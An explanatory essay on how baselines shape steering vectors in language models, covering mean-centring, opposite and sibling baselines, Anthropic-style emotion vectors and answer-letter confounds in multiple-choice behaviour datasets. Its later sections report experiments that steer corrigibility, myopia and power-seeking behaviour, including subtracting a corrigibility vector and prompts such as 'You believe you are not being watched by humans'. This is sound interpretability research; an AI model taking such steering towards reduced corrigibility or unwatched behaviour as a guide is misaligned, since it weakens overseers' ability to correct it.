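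The second test changed the genre of stories. GPT-2 Small continued the first half of a story in one genre for 80 tokens while a centred vector steered it towards another. Jorgensen and colleagues counted word stems that occurred in only one genre's stories. In all three combinations they tried (fantasy to science fiction, sports to fantasy, science fiction to sports), stems from the new genre became more common and stems from the old one became less common. They compared these results only with unsteered text, so the test shows that centred vectors steer, but not whether centring improved them.

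The third test is the cleanest, because only the subtraction changes. A function vector makes a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital, without instructions or examples. A simple way to get one is to average the model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples of the task. Adding the vector while the model reads "England:" should make it produce "London". Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on six tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with and without subtracting the average activation on ordinary text. At layer 15, accuracy was 45.7% with the subtraction and 29.2% without it. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. The other four (antonyms, capitalisation, past tense and plurals) improved only slightly. The raw average was also a weak starting point, since the more elaborate method from the paper that introduced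 function vectors works better.

Centring helped at some layers of GPT-J but not others. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy is strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers didn't predict the gain. This fits poorly with the simple account, in which a longer offset should do more damage. They couldn't explain the result, but suggested that other structure in the activations, such as separate clusters, might matter too. If activations form clusters, a single average may not estimate the offset well for any of them.

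### What average text leaves in

Every text in the sports set is a story, is at most about ten lines long, and was written by a chatbot. Few documents in a sample of web pages have any of these attributes. The fraction of texts with each attribute therefore differs by close to 1 between the two sets, and the centred "sports" vector contains nearly the full amount of all three.

The sports tokens in the table fit this. Subtracting average text gave tokens that would suit any breathless short story, and they were recognisably about sport only when mixed stories were subtracted. The mixed stories were presumably also short and written by the same chatbot, so subtracting them would have cancelled those attributes as well as the attribute of being a story.

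The printed samples from the genre test show a similar problem in the model's output. In the five stories steered from science fiction towards sports, GPT-2 Small wrote about swords, battles, death and surging emotion, but never mentioned a sport. The test scored word stems that appear only in the sports stories, which could include general words of struggle and excitement, so the score could rise without any sport in the text. Five samples can't establish this, but they match what we would expect from the centred token list.

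The loving texts have the same weakness. GPT-3.5 had to write four lines each time, and four of the five samples in the paper begin with "You are the", followed by light or sunshine. Subtracting the average of web text from the average of 500 such texts should leave a vector that contains rhyme, the second person and greeting-card vocabulary as well as affection. The toxicity and sentiment classifiers can't distinguish the effects of these features, because all of them make a continuation sound nicer.

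"Ordinary" text also has attributes of its own, and subtracting its average pushes the vector away from them. Jorgensen and colleagues list the lowest-scoring tokens for the centred genre vectors as well as the highest. The lowest include "Advertisement", "News", "Reply" and "USD" for fantasy, and "Reuters", "Opinion" and "votes" for science fiction. The vectors point away from web pages and news reports because the baseline contained many of them. If the baseline were novels or computer code, the vectors would point away from those instead.

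None of this matters if one wants the whole bundle of features. ojorgensen averaged activations from ChatGPT's imitations of Shakespeare, subtracted the average of ordinary text, and used the resulting vector to steer GPT-2 Small on a prompt about a girl with a goose egg. The unsteered model drifted into American football, while the steered model wrote of maidens, beauty and a fair queen, a reasonable result for a vector meant to capture a style.

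### Centring since 2025

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey from February 2025, listed mean-centring among the established refinements of steering vectors. Since then, researchers have commonly used mean-centring for a narrower purpose than the original one. To get a vector for a single word, they subtract the average over other words in the same prompt.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models notice concepts that experimenters insert into their activations. It prompts the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word, records the activation just before the reply, and subtracts the average over other random words. This removes the offset along with the effects of the request and the chat format, because the baseline contains them too. Subtracting the average of web text would have left those effects of the request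 and format in. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the same method with the prompt "Here is a word" and 99 baseline words.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts an average over 100 words for a different purpose, to compare directions, because the component that all words share would otherwise dominate the cosines between them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures what remains after the subtraction. For 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the cosine between two concept vectors averaged 0.032, so little of a common direction was left. The standard deviation was 0.281, about twenty times what random directions in that space would give. Many pairs of concepts are therefore still strongly related or opposed, as one would hope if the vectors carry meaning.

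Some recent methods remove more than the average of neutral text. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) finds the main directions along which activations vary across 40 neutral stories, then removes the part of each emotion vector that lies along them. Subtracting an average cancels only what is constant across neutral text. This step also removes features that vary within it, such as length or register, but risks removing part of the emotion too.

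Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared emotion vectors with and without this step in two small Qwen2.5 models, using 12,810 neutral texts. The step made the vectors better at telling emotions apart in new text, but it didn't consistently help a classifier use them to predict positive or negative sentiment. The effect on steering was clearer. They built a vector from the positive emotions minus the negative ones and compared it with 50 random directions of the same length. With the step, the emotion vector moved the model's sentiment answers more than any of the random directions did, whereas without it at least one random direction moved them more.

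There is less evidence that centring alone helps. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) first subtracts the average of neutral prompts, then gives more weight to prompts on which the model clearly favours one of two contrasting concepts. The resulting vectors track the target concept better than those from an ordinary difference in means, but the gain may come entirely from the weighting.

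Xenos and colleagues compared two averages on 50 concepts in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In all three models, subtracting the average over all the concepts in the collection steered better than subtracting the average of concept-free text.

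## How does the vector change with an opposite, a sibling or an uninstructed baseline?

Subtracting a baseline removes what it shares with the target set, so a baseline that closely resembles the target leaves a narrower vector. If the target is a set of happy stories, ordinary text removes little beyond what is common to all text, while sad stories remove almost everything except the mood. But subtracting sad stories also adds the negative of sadness to the vector, so a closer baseline isn't automatically better.

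### Opposites

Loving text and hateful text are both emotional, usually about people, and often intense. Subtracting hateful text's activations from loving text's cancels these shared features, whereas subtracting those of ordinary text leaves them in the vector. But as with the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracting the opposite also makes the vector push away from hate if the model represents love and hate as separate directions.

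Subtracting an opposite can cancel a large part of the vector. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, the difference-in-means vectors for "angry" and "happy" had a cosine of +0.69 at layer 24, so steering towards one also steered substantially towards the other. Removing the main direction shared by the study's four emotion vectors changed this cosine to −0.56, but did not completely fix the steering. The "sad" vector was barely aligned with the shared direction, which may therefore represent energetic delivery more than emotion in general. Subtracting the "happy" vector from the "angry" one would have cancelled this direction without an extra step.

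Many properties have no natural opposite, and others have several. The opposite of "happy" could be "sad", "angry" or "bored", and each gives a different vector. For behaviours, a contrary instruction can serve as the opposite, as in the audit of 53 personality traits mentioned earlier. Both sides of the subtraction then contain an instruction, so the effect of being instructed at all also cancels.

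### The same prompt without the instruction

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for instructions such as "format the output as JSON" (a notation for structured data). They paired each request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with the same request plus the instruction. For each pair, they subtracted the plain prompt's last-token activation from the instructed prompt's, which cancels the content the two prompts share, such as the topic of Messi. They then averaged these differences over many requests.

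When the baseline has no instruction, everything the instruction adds stays in the vector, including the associations of its words. Stolfo and colleagues looked up the vocabulary items that the vectors pointed to most strongly in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. The JSON vector gave brackets and "json", and the German vector gave German words such as "die" and "dies". But the Urdu vector gave "Islam", "Pakistan" and "Pak", and the Hindi vector gave "Indian", "raj" and "India". These lists are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the Urdu vector contains the subject of Pakistan as well as the language. An instruction to answer in Punjabi might be a better baseline for Urdu, because it would cancel the general request for another language and perhaps some of the regional associations.

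The vectors carry a usable part of the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues gave four small models requests without any formatting instruction and added the vector at one layer, at every token position. They moved each activation along the vector to the average level for instructed prompts, instead of using a fixed coefficient. The models' outputs satisfied the missing instruction about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% without steering, when a model might comply by accident, for example by not using commas. The 30% includes instructions that the researchers left unsteered because no layer had helped in validation.

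### The full dataset

Some behaviours have no opposite and no instruction that can be removed to create a baseline. For example, reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, sometimes backtrack by abandoning one approach and trying another. Nobody has a ready collection of reasoning chains that differ only in backtracking, so *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* subtracts the average activation over the whole dataset.

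The dataset consisted of reasoning chains that small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 wrote for 500 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the parts of each chain by behaviour, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example. For each behaviour, the target average covered the token just before a labelled passage and up to ten tokens of the passage. On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector made that behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made it less common.

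If both averages covered the same kind of text, including the target examples in the baseline would shorten the vector without changing its direction. But the target windows cluster around the beginnings of passages, whereas the baseline covers whole chains, so the vectors probably contain something about starting a new sentence. This can't be the main component, because the vectors for most of the behaviours point in distinct directions, and a large shared component would make them nearly parallel.

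The full-dataset baseline also depends on what the model usually does. If the chains are mostly deduction, the backtracking vector points away from deduction in particular.

### Siblings

A sibling baseline consists of other members of the target's category. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) used one in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* because they wanted to steer towards a style without knowing which style the model would otherwise adopt. They subtracted the average over all the other styles, which takes only $n$ vectors for $n$ styles, whereas contrasting every style with every other would take $n(n-1)$.

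Konen and colleagues built emotion vectors from about 5,000 Reddit comments that expressed joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise or disgust. The joy vector was the average activation on joyful comments minus the average on the rest. This cancels whatever emotional Reddit comments have in common, such as informality. With only two styles, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews, the sibling baseline is the opposite.

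Steering Alpaca-7B, a model from 2023, with these vectors shifted the sentiment and emotion of its answers to open questions such as "How do you define art?" It had no notable effect on answers to factual questions, which leave little room for mood. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline in an evaluation with human raters.

Konen and colleagues average over all the texts outside the target style, so a style with more texts gets more weight. Khan and colleagues, who took eight emotions from the same Reddit dataset, weight the seven non-target emotions equally.

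Other studies subtract the average over all $K$ classes, including the target. Including the target changes only the vector's length, by the earlier formula for a baseline that contains target examples. If the classes are weighted equally, the target makes up $1/K$ of the baseline, so the vector is $(K-1)/K$ times as long as it would be with only the other classes in the baseline.

With six emotions, the vector keeps 83% of its length, and with 171 it keeps 99.4%. The $K$ vectors also add up to zero. Each describes where its emotion lies relative to the others and leaves out what all the emotions share. A joy vector built this way may therefore do less to make a flat text emotional than one built against neutral text.

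### The list of siblings matters

The choice of siblings on the list matters much more than whether the list includes the target. Suppose every emotional text contains three components of length 1, all at right angles. The first is common to all emotional text, the second is valence (+1 for pleasant emotions and −1 for unpleasant ones), and the third is specific to the particular emotion. Neutral text contains none of them. The vector for "happy" then depends on the baseline as follows.

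| Baseline | Being emotional | General positivity | Specific to happiness | Cosine with the specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Sad | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Sad, afraid, angry, guilty | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Proud, calm, sad, afraid | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Proud, calm, loving, grateful | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |

(The cosines also take into account the baseline emotions' own specific components, which enter with a minus sign.)

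When the baseline is four unpleasant emotions, the "happy" vector contains twice as much general positivity as happiness-specific content. Steering with it could make a text calm, proud or grateful as easily as happy. The same dataset and formula give a much more specific "sad" vector. Three of its four siblings are also unpleasant, so it contains only half a unit of general negativity, and its cosine with the part specific to sadness is 0.82.

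The extra positivity does no harm if someone only wants cheerful replies, but it matters if they call the result a happiness vector and draw conclusions about happiness from it.

### Anthropic's emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) combined a sibling baseline with a balanced design and a final cleaning step. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their employer, Anthropic, made.

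1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 story premises, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence.
2. They had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of emotion and premise, which makes 205,200 stories. Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, without using the emotion word or a direct synonym.
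3. They ran the model on each story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions.
5. They generated emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and found the principal components of the activations on them. They kept the leading components that together explain 50% of the variance, and removed these from every emotion vector.

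If the components kept in the last step are $\mathbf{u}_1,\dots,\mathbf{u}_m$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the final vector is

$$\mathbf{v}' \;=\; \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Each premise is equally common for every emotion, so neighbours and fences cancel in step 4. So do Claude's general prose style and the features common to all emotional stories. Step 5, the neutral-text step described earlier, here targets differences such as that between discussing code and history. Sofroniew and colleagues added it because things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected how strongly the model's activations lined up with the vectors. It reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but their main findings also held without it.

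Neither step removes Claude's stock ways of portraying a particular emotion. In two of the five printed stories for "nervous", someone wipes their palms on their jeans, and in two of the five for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack. These details accompany the emotion whatever the premise, and the neutral dialogues are unlikely to contain them. A vector built from sweaty palms may respond weakly to a nervous character who shows no bodily signs, though sweaty palms are arguably part of nervousness.

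The list of siblings is also unbalanced. About 50 of the 171 words name plainly pleasant states and about 100 name unpleasant ones. If pleasant words count as +1, unpleasant ones as −1 and the rest as 0, the average valence is about −0.3. Subtracting that average would leave "happy" with 1.3 units of general positivity and "sad" with only 0.7 units of negativity, in the units of the example above.

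To check the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions and confirmed that the emotion was present. In a large collection of other documents, the passages that activated a vector most strongly illustrated the right emotion. They also wrote 12 scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a dog's death for "sad", and these strongly activated the matching vectors.

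Their most controlled test varied the dose in a prompt where a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. In the later layers, the response along the "terrified" vector was higher for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. The rest of the wording was identical, so topic and style can't explain the difference.

In a steering test, Claude chose between pairs of activities, and these choices determined each activity's Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

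These results are good evidence that the vectors track emotion and affect the model's behaviour. They don't show how specific each vector is, because a vector containing only general positivity might also raise the ratings. Valence was the main axis along which the emotion vectors differed, accounting for about a quarter of their variance. Sofroniew and colleagues say the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

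### The same recipe on open models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories to the same design and used the same baseline. The results closely matched the original. The main axis again separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and explained 26.7% of the variance. It correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

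The neutral-text step removed 18% of the variance of Gemma's vectors but raised that correlation only from 0.68 to 0.72, so most of the emotional structure was already present after the sibling subtraction.

Much of this structure was also present before the model did any computation. Hollowell built a second set of vectors from Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. In this set, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96, and the main axis had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings. Embeddings take no account of context, so both results must come from the stories' vocabulary.

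Stock bodily details also seem to have had an effect. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 other documents and looked at the 20 passages that each vector responded to most strongly. For 16 vectors in the fear family, the 320 top places contained only 72 distinct passages. Hollowell says the whole family acts like one "racing-heart detector" at these extremes. The vectors still differ from one another, but their strongest responses in ordinary text don't distinguish one kind of fear from another.

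Hollowell did no steering. Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, ran the full recipe on Llama 3.1 8B and tested steering. The vectors recognised emotions well, ranking the intended one first in 9 of the 12 scenarios, but steering with them moved the ratings of activities in the wrong direction for 32 of 35 emotions, usually by a few points at most. Evidently, a vector that recognises an emotion well won't necessarily steer as intended. Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, because adding a positive emotion sharply lowered the ratings of unsafe activities. However, an earlier, smaller run on the same model moved ratings in the expected direction for all ten emotions tested, so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

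In all of these studies, a single model writes all the stories for a given set of vectors, so any bias from the storyteller is fixed. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* instead has two models each write a set of stories and extracts vectors from both models on both sets, to separate a model's representation of an emotion from the storyteller's habits.

### Five baselines for mathematical concepts

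Mathematical concepts, unlike emotions, have exact definitions against which a vector can be checked. The relations between these concepts are also exact. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, used such relations to examine what concept vectors contain. A Llama model wrote up to 90 short texts for each of 201 concepts, and Gangloff recorded other models' activations at the last token of each text.

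Gangloff then built vectors from the same target texts in five ways. Three methods each subtract a different baseline, and the other two subtract generic mathematics and then remove further directions. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Separation is the chance that a text about a concept scores higher on that concept's vector than a text about something else, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show how texts about a special case, such as abelian groups, score on the broader concept (groups) and on an unrelated concept, on a scale where a concept's own texts score 1.

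| Construction | Separation | Average cosine between two concepts' vectors | Score on broader concept | Score on unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus non-mathematical text | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Minus generic mathematics | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Minus generic mathematics, general mathematics direction removed | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Minus generic mathematics, top 10 principal components removed | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
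| Minus the average over all concepts | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.76 | −0.03 |

With a single generic corpus as the baseline, the vectors for two unrelated concepts are nearly parallel. A text about abelian groups scores almost as high on an unrelated concept as on "group". Subtracting the average over sibling concepts removes the component the vectors share and brings the unrelated score to about zero. Removing ten principal components instead improves separation almost as much but leaves the vectors just as aligned, so a good separation score doesn't show that the shared component is gone.

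Strong steering made the common component visible. When Gangloff added the vectors built against generic mathematics at 1.3 times the typical length of an activation, 94% of the words in the output were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then". Neither random vectors nor the vector from non-mathematical text to generic mathematics had this effect. The concept texts were expositions, worked solutions and tutorials, which presumably contained more step-by-step argument than the generic corpus. The sibling texts have the same style, so subtracting their average cancels it.

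The sibling baseline made the vectors more specific but didn't make them effective for steering. At moderate strength, adding a concept's vector moved the model's representation of its own output towards the concept for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model, and for 36 of 53 in the smaller one. But when a separate language model compared steered and unsteered texts, it didn't rate the steered texts as more related to the concept. Insensitivity alone doesn't explain this result, because the separate model could detect a single inserted sentence about the concept.

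Emotion vectors from the same procedure were better at raising the probability of their own names. When Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much a vector raised their probability, the name of an emotion typically came between 20th and 60th for its own vector, while the more technical mathematical names ranked between about 1,500th and 29,000th. Gangloff suggests that this is because the next word of an emotional text often reflects its tone, while the next word of a proof is often a connective that would be the same for any concept.

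### What the sibling baseline misses

Gangloff compared the vectors with simple word statistics from the same texts. These statistics weight each word or word pair more heavily if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others, and otherwise ignore word order. The word statistics separated the concepts with a score of 0.98, compared with 0.72–0.79 for the vectors across four models. Reading only the last token puts the vectors at a disadvantage, but averaging over all tokens raised their score only to 0.95–0.97, still below the word statistics.

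The vectors also reflected how closely two concepts are related, but word statistics again did just as well. Once Gangloff removed the part of the vectors' scores that word statistics could predict, the scores no longer reflected how closely the concepts are related. The vectors didn't reflect which of two related concepts includes the other, or which objects are examples of a concept.

A group is abelian if the order in which you combine its elements doesn't matter. The integers form an abelian group under addition, but $S_3$, the group of all rearrangements of three objects, is not abelian. Yet texts about $S_3$ scored higher on the "abelian group" vector than texts about the integers. $S_3$ is the standard first example of a group in which order matters, so texts about it discuss order a lot. A sibling baseline leaves this topic in the vector because texts about other concepts seldom discuss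 it.

The models did represent the missing relation. A classifier trained on activations for statements such as "$S_3$ is an abelian group" could tell true statements from near misses, even when they were about concepts absent from its training data. It scored about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one, on the same scale as separation. The same kind of classifier failed when trained on word counts.

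Gangloff recovered part of the relation by subtracting the mean activation for non-examples of a concept from the mean for examples. The activations were taken at the object's name in questions of the form "Is $x$ an abelian group?" On objects left out of the calculation, the resulting vectors scored 0.82–0.89 at telling examples from non-examples, while the standard vectors scored 0.44–0.52, no better than guessing. But on the hardest comparisons, such as the integers against $S_3$, the new vectors got at most two of six right when applied to longer texts about the objects.

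The new vectors differ from the standard ones in their texts and token position as well as their baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much the baseline contributed. Gangloff proposes testing every combination of the three.

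## When does the vector capture the answer format instead of the behaviour?

A vector captures the answer format when the behaviour and the form of the answer coincide in the data. If the answer that shows the behaviour is always labelled "A", or if all the model's right answers contain the word "contradiction", the subtraction leaves that letter or word in the vector. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists answer format, length, syntax, shared vocabulary and task framing as ways the two sets of prompts often differ. Format is especially easy to miss because researchers often test a vector on questions in the same format they used to build it.

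### One question, two letters

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2023, also cited as Panickssery et al.) introduced a widely used way to build behaviour vectors from multiple-choice questions. Each question has two answers, labelled (A) and (B), and one of them shows the behaviour. One question, for example, is about replacing the model's core goal with a new one. (A) is to accept the change and (B) is to object, so (A) is the target answer for a corrigibility vector.

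1. Append the target letter to the question, run the model, and record the activation at the letter.
2. Do the same with the other letter.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.
4. When the model answers a new prompt, add the vector at every token position after the prompt.

The letter is a sensible place to read the activation because it commits the model to an answer. When Rimsky and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat continue writing after a letter, it typically justified that choice, even when it would normally have disagreed. The activation at the letter should therefore reflect the answer the model is about to justify.

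The two prompts in a pair share the whole question, so subtraction cancels its content. The prompts still differ in both the behaviour and the letter, although Rimsky and colleagues expected the shared question to cancel the confounds too. No pair can be matched on the letter, because the letter selects the answer. When they plotted the activations, those for "A" and those for "B" always formed separate clusters, while clusters for the behaviour appeared only in later layers.

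### How much of the letter gets into the vector

Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the difference that the behaviour makes and $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ the activation for "A" minus the activation for "B". Suppose "A" is the target answer in a share $p$ of the questions. The target set then has "A" in a share $p$ of its prompts, and the baseline, which always has the other letter, has it in a share $1-p$. The difference in means is

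$$\mathbf{v} \;=\; \mathbf{d} \;+\; (2p-1)\,\boldsymbol{\ell}$$

If "A" is always the target, the vector contains the whole of $\boldsymbol{\ell}$. If "A" is the target in 70% of the questions, the vector contains 0.4 of $\boldsymbol{\ell}$, which could still be a lot. For example, if $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ is three times as long as $\mathbf{d}$ and at right angles to it, the vector's cosine similarity with $\mathbf{d}$ is 0.64 at 70% and 0.32 at 100%.

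Assigning the letters at random brings $p$ close to one half, but with 250 questions the vector typically still contains about 0.06 of $\boldsymbol{\ell}$. Using every question twice, with the answers in both orders, removes $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ completely.

An answer's letter or position alone is enough to produce a direction. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) deliberately built vectors from the position where a model writing multiple-choice questions was going to put the right answer. Subtracting the mean activation for one position from the mean for another gave a vector that moved the model's activations towards the second position.

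Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used an unbalanced design in *CBMAS*. They built vectors for sycophancy, reassurance and two other behaviours in GPT-2 Small, from 200 questions each, and (A) was always the answer that showed the behaviour. They subtracted the activation after "I choose (B)" from the activation after "I choose (A)", then measured success as the model's score for "A" minus its score for "B". A vector that encoded only the letter would pass this test. Ismail and colleagues also tried a random vector and one at right angles to the steering vector, and neither had much effect. These controls show that the direction matters, but not whether it represents reassurance or the letter "A". Swapping the letters in half of the test questions would help to separate the two.

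Open-ended questions provide another check, because the model doesn't answer them by choosing a letter. Rimsky and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat with their vectors as it answered such questions, and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The average corrigibility rating was 2.30 with the vector subtracted, 2.82 without steering and 4.70 with the vector added. For myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), the ratings were 0.20, 1.65 and 4.38. So these two vectors must capture more than a preference for an answer letter. The refusal vector hardly changed the ratings, which were 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62.

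### Forty datasets with balanced letters

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first large test of the method, on 40 datasets. Most came from a collection for which a language model wrote 1,000 questions about each of many traits and opinions, such as a desire for power or an interest in science. They balanced the answer letters, and "Yes" and "No" in the datasets that used those answers. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, which are both now old.

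Their measure, "steerability", is based on logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each test question, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the target answer's. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. Steerability is the slope of that line. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is named after.

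Steerability varied widely even within a dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Tan and colleagues grouped the questions by whether the target answer was "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No", and found large differences between the groups. The corrigibility vector worked better when the target was "B", while the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was "A". Vectors tended to work better when the target was "Yes" than when it was "No", but neither letter was consistently better across datasets.

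These two factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues report the shares for each dataset and give no overall percentage.

This differs from the tendency of language models to favour an answer because of its letter or position, since a fixed preference for "A" moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An imbalance in the data can't explain the result either, because Tan and colleagues had removed it. Balancing cancels $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ from the average, but it can't make the later layers respond to the vector in the same way whichever letter marks the target.

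Averages can hide the problem. Suppose one unit of steering raises the target answer by 1 point relative to the other answer, but also raises "A" by 1.5 points relative to "B". The slope is then 2.5 when "A" is the target and −0.5 when "B" is. Over a balanced dataset the average is 1, which looks like success even though steering lowers the target answer relative to the other one on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of slopes in some datasets, including the one for myopia, a behaviour that Rimsky and colleagues had steered successfully in free-form answers.

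Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors under changed prompts. They added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans", to either the user's message or the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering worked somewhat less well on average, especially in Qwen. Transfer was better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show. All of these tests kept the lettered answers, so they don't show how well the vectors would work in another format.

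Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompt. The differences in steerability therefore come largely from the datasets.

### What later work confirmed

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, confirmed the unreliability on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They used only Llama 2 7B Chat, which earlier work had already tested, so their results aren't evidence about newer models. They didn't repeat the breakdown by answer letter.

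Some of the seven prompt types used to build the vectors contain no answer letter. In these, the contrast comes from instructions or worked examples that encourage the behaviour on one side and discourage it on the other, and the activation comes from the last token before the answer. The letter's token can't enter such a vector directly, though information about which letter the model will write still can. These vectors steered about as well as the others, and no more reliably.

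Vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had similar average effects, but the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because vectors from repeated large samples of a single prompt type had cos
ine similarities above 0.99. Two vectors for the same behaviour with a cosine similarity of 0.07 are nearly orthogonal, so most of at least one of them must be specific to its prompts.

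The answer letters are therefore only part of the problem. Braun (2026) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that adding one fixed vector is often too simple an intervention, because many behaviours don't correspond to a single direction. In line with this, steering was more reliable on datasets where the activation differences from individual questions pointed the same way.

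*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested more directly whether a vector follows the letter or the meaning, by building the vector with one assignment of answer symbols to meanings and then changing the assignment. If "A" meant "acceptable" when the vector was built and "B" means "acceptable" now, a vector for acceptability should make "B" more likely, while a vector for the letter should still make "A" more likely. On NormBank, a dataset about social norms, the original symbol had a larger effect than the meaning under all five reassignments. On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of social judgements, the meaning had the larger effect. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the symbol had the larger effect overall, but a Qwen model showed the opposite pattern. The tendency to follow the symbol emerged in the late layers.

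### The answer the model already prefers

A subtler confound remains even when the answer letters are balanced. Researchers often build a "correctness" vector by subtracting activations on wrong answers from activations on right ones. A competent model usually gives the right answer a higher probability, so the vector may represent which answer the model was going to give instead of which answer is correct.

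Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, separated correctness from the model's own preference by looking at questions where the model preferred a wrong answer. They built a vector for Gemma 3 4B from right answers minus wrong ones, then applied it to new questions about social bias and safety. The vector pushed the model towards the answer it already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. They measured preferences by averaging over different orders of the options, and the effect of steering on the full text of the answers, so a preference for a letter can't explain this result.

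The vector's direction similarly depended on the source data. Two vectors were both computed as the average of right-answer minus wrong-answer activations, but from different questions. The vector from questions where the model preferred the right answer pointed almost opposite to the one from questions where it preferred the wrong answer, at least in a two-dimensional projection of the activations.

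Yu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on pairs of wrong answers to predict which one the model had assigned a higher probability. The classifier for Qwen2.5 7B picked the right answer to 78% of new science questions, although it had seen no right answers in training. A classifier trained to make the same prediction on pairs drawn from all the answers, using only pairs with a large gap in probability, scored 79%. A direction can therefore look like a correctness direction even when its training labels contain no information about correctness.

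This confound might explain some of the cases where Tan and colleagues saw steering shift the model's answers in the wrong direction, but nobody has checked this on their datasets.

### A vector that switched labels

The logic problems of Yuan and Vlachos provide the clearest case of a vector that captured a label. Each problem gives a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise or "contradiction" if the two conflict. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

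Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was nearly perfect on the two kinds of rule where that answer was correct and scored zero on the two where it was wrong. In a set of 16,384 problems, it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

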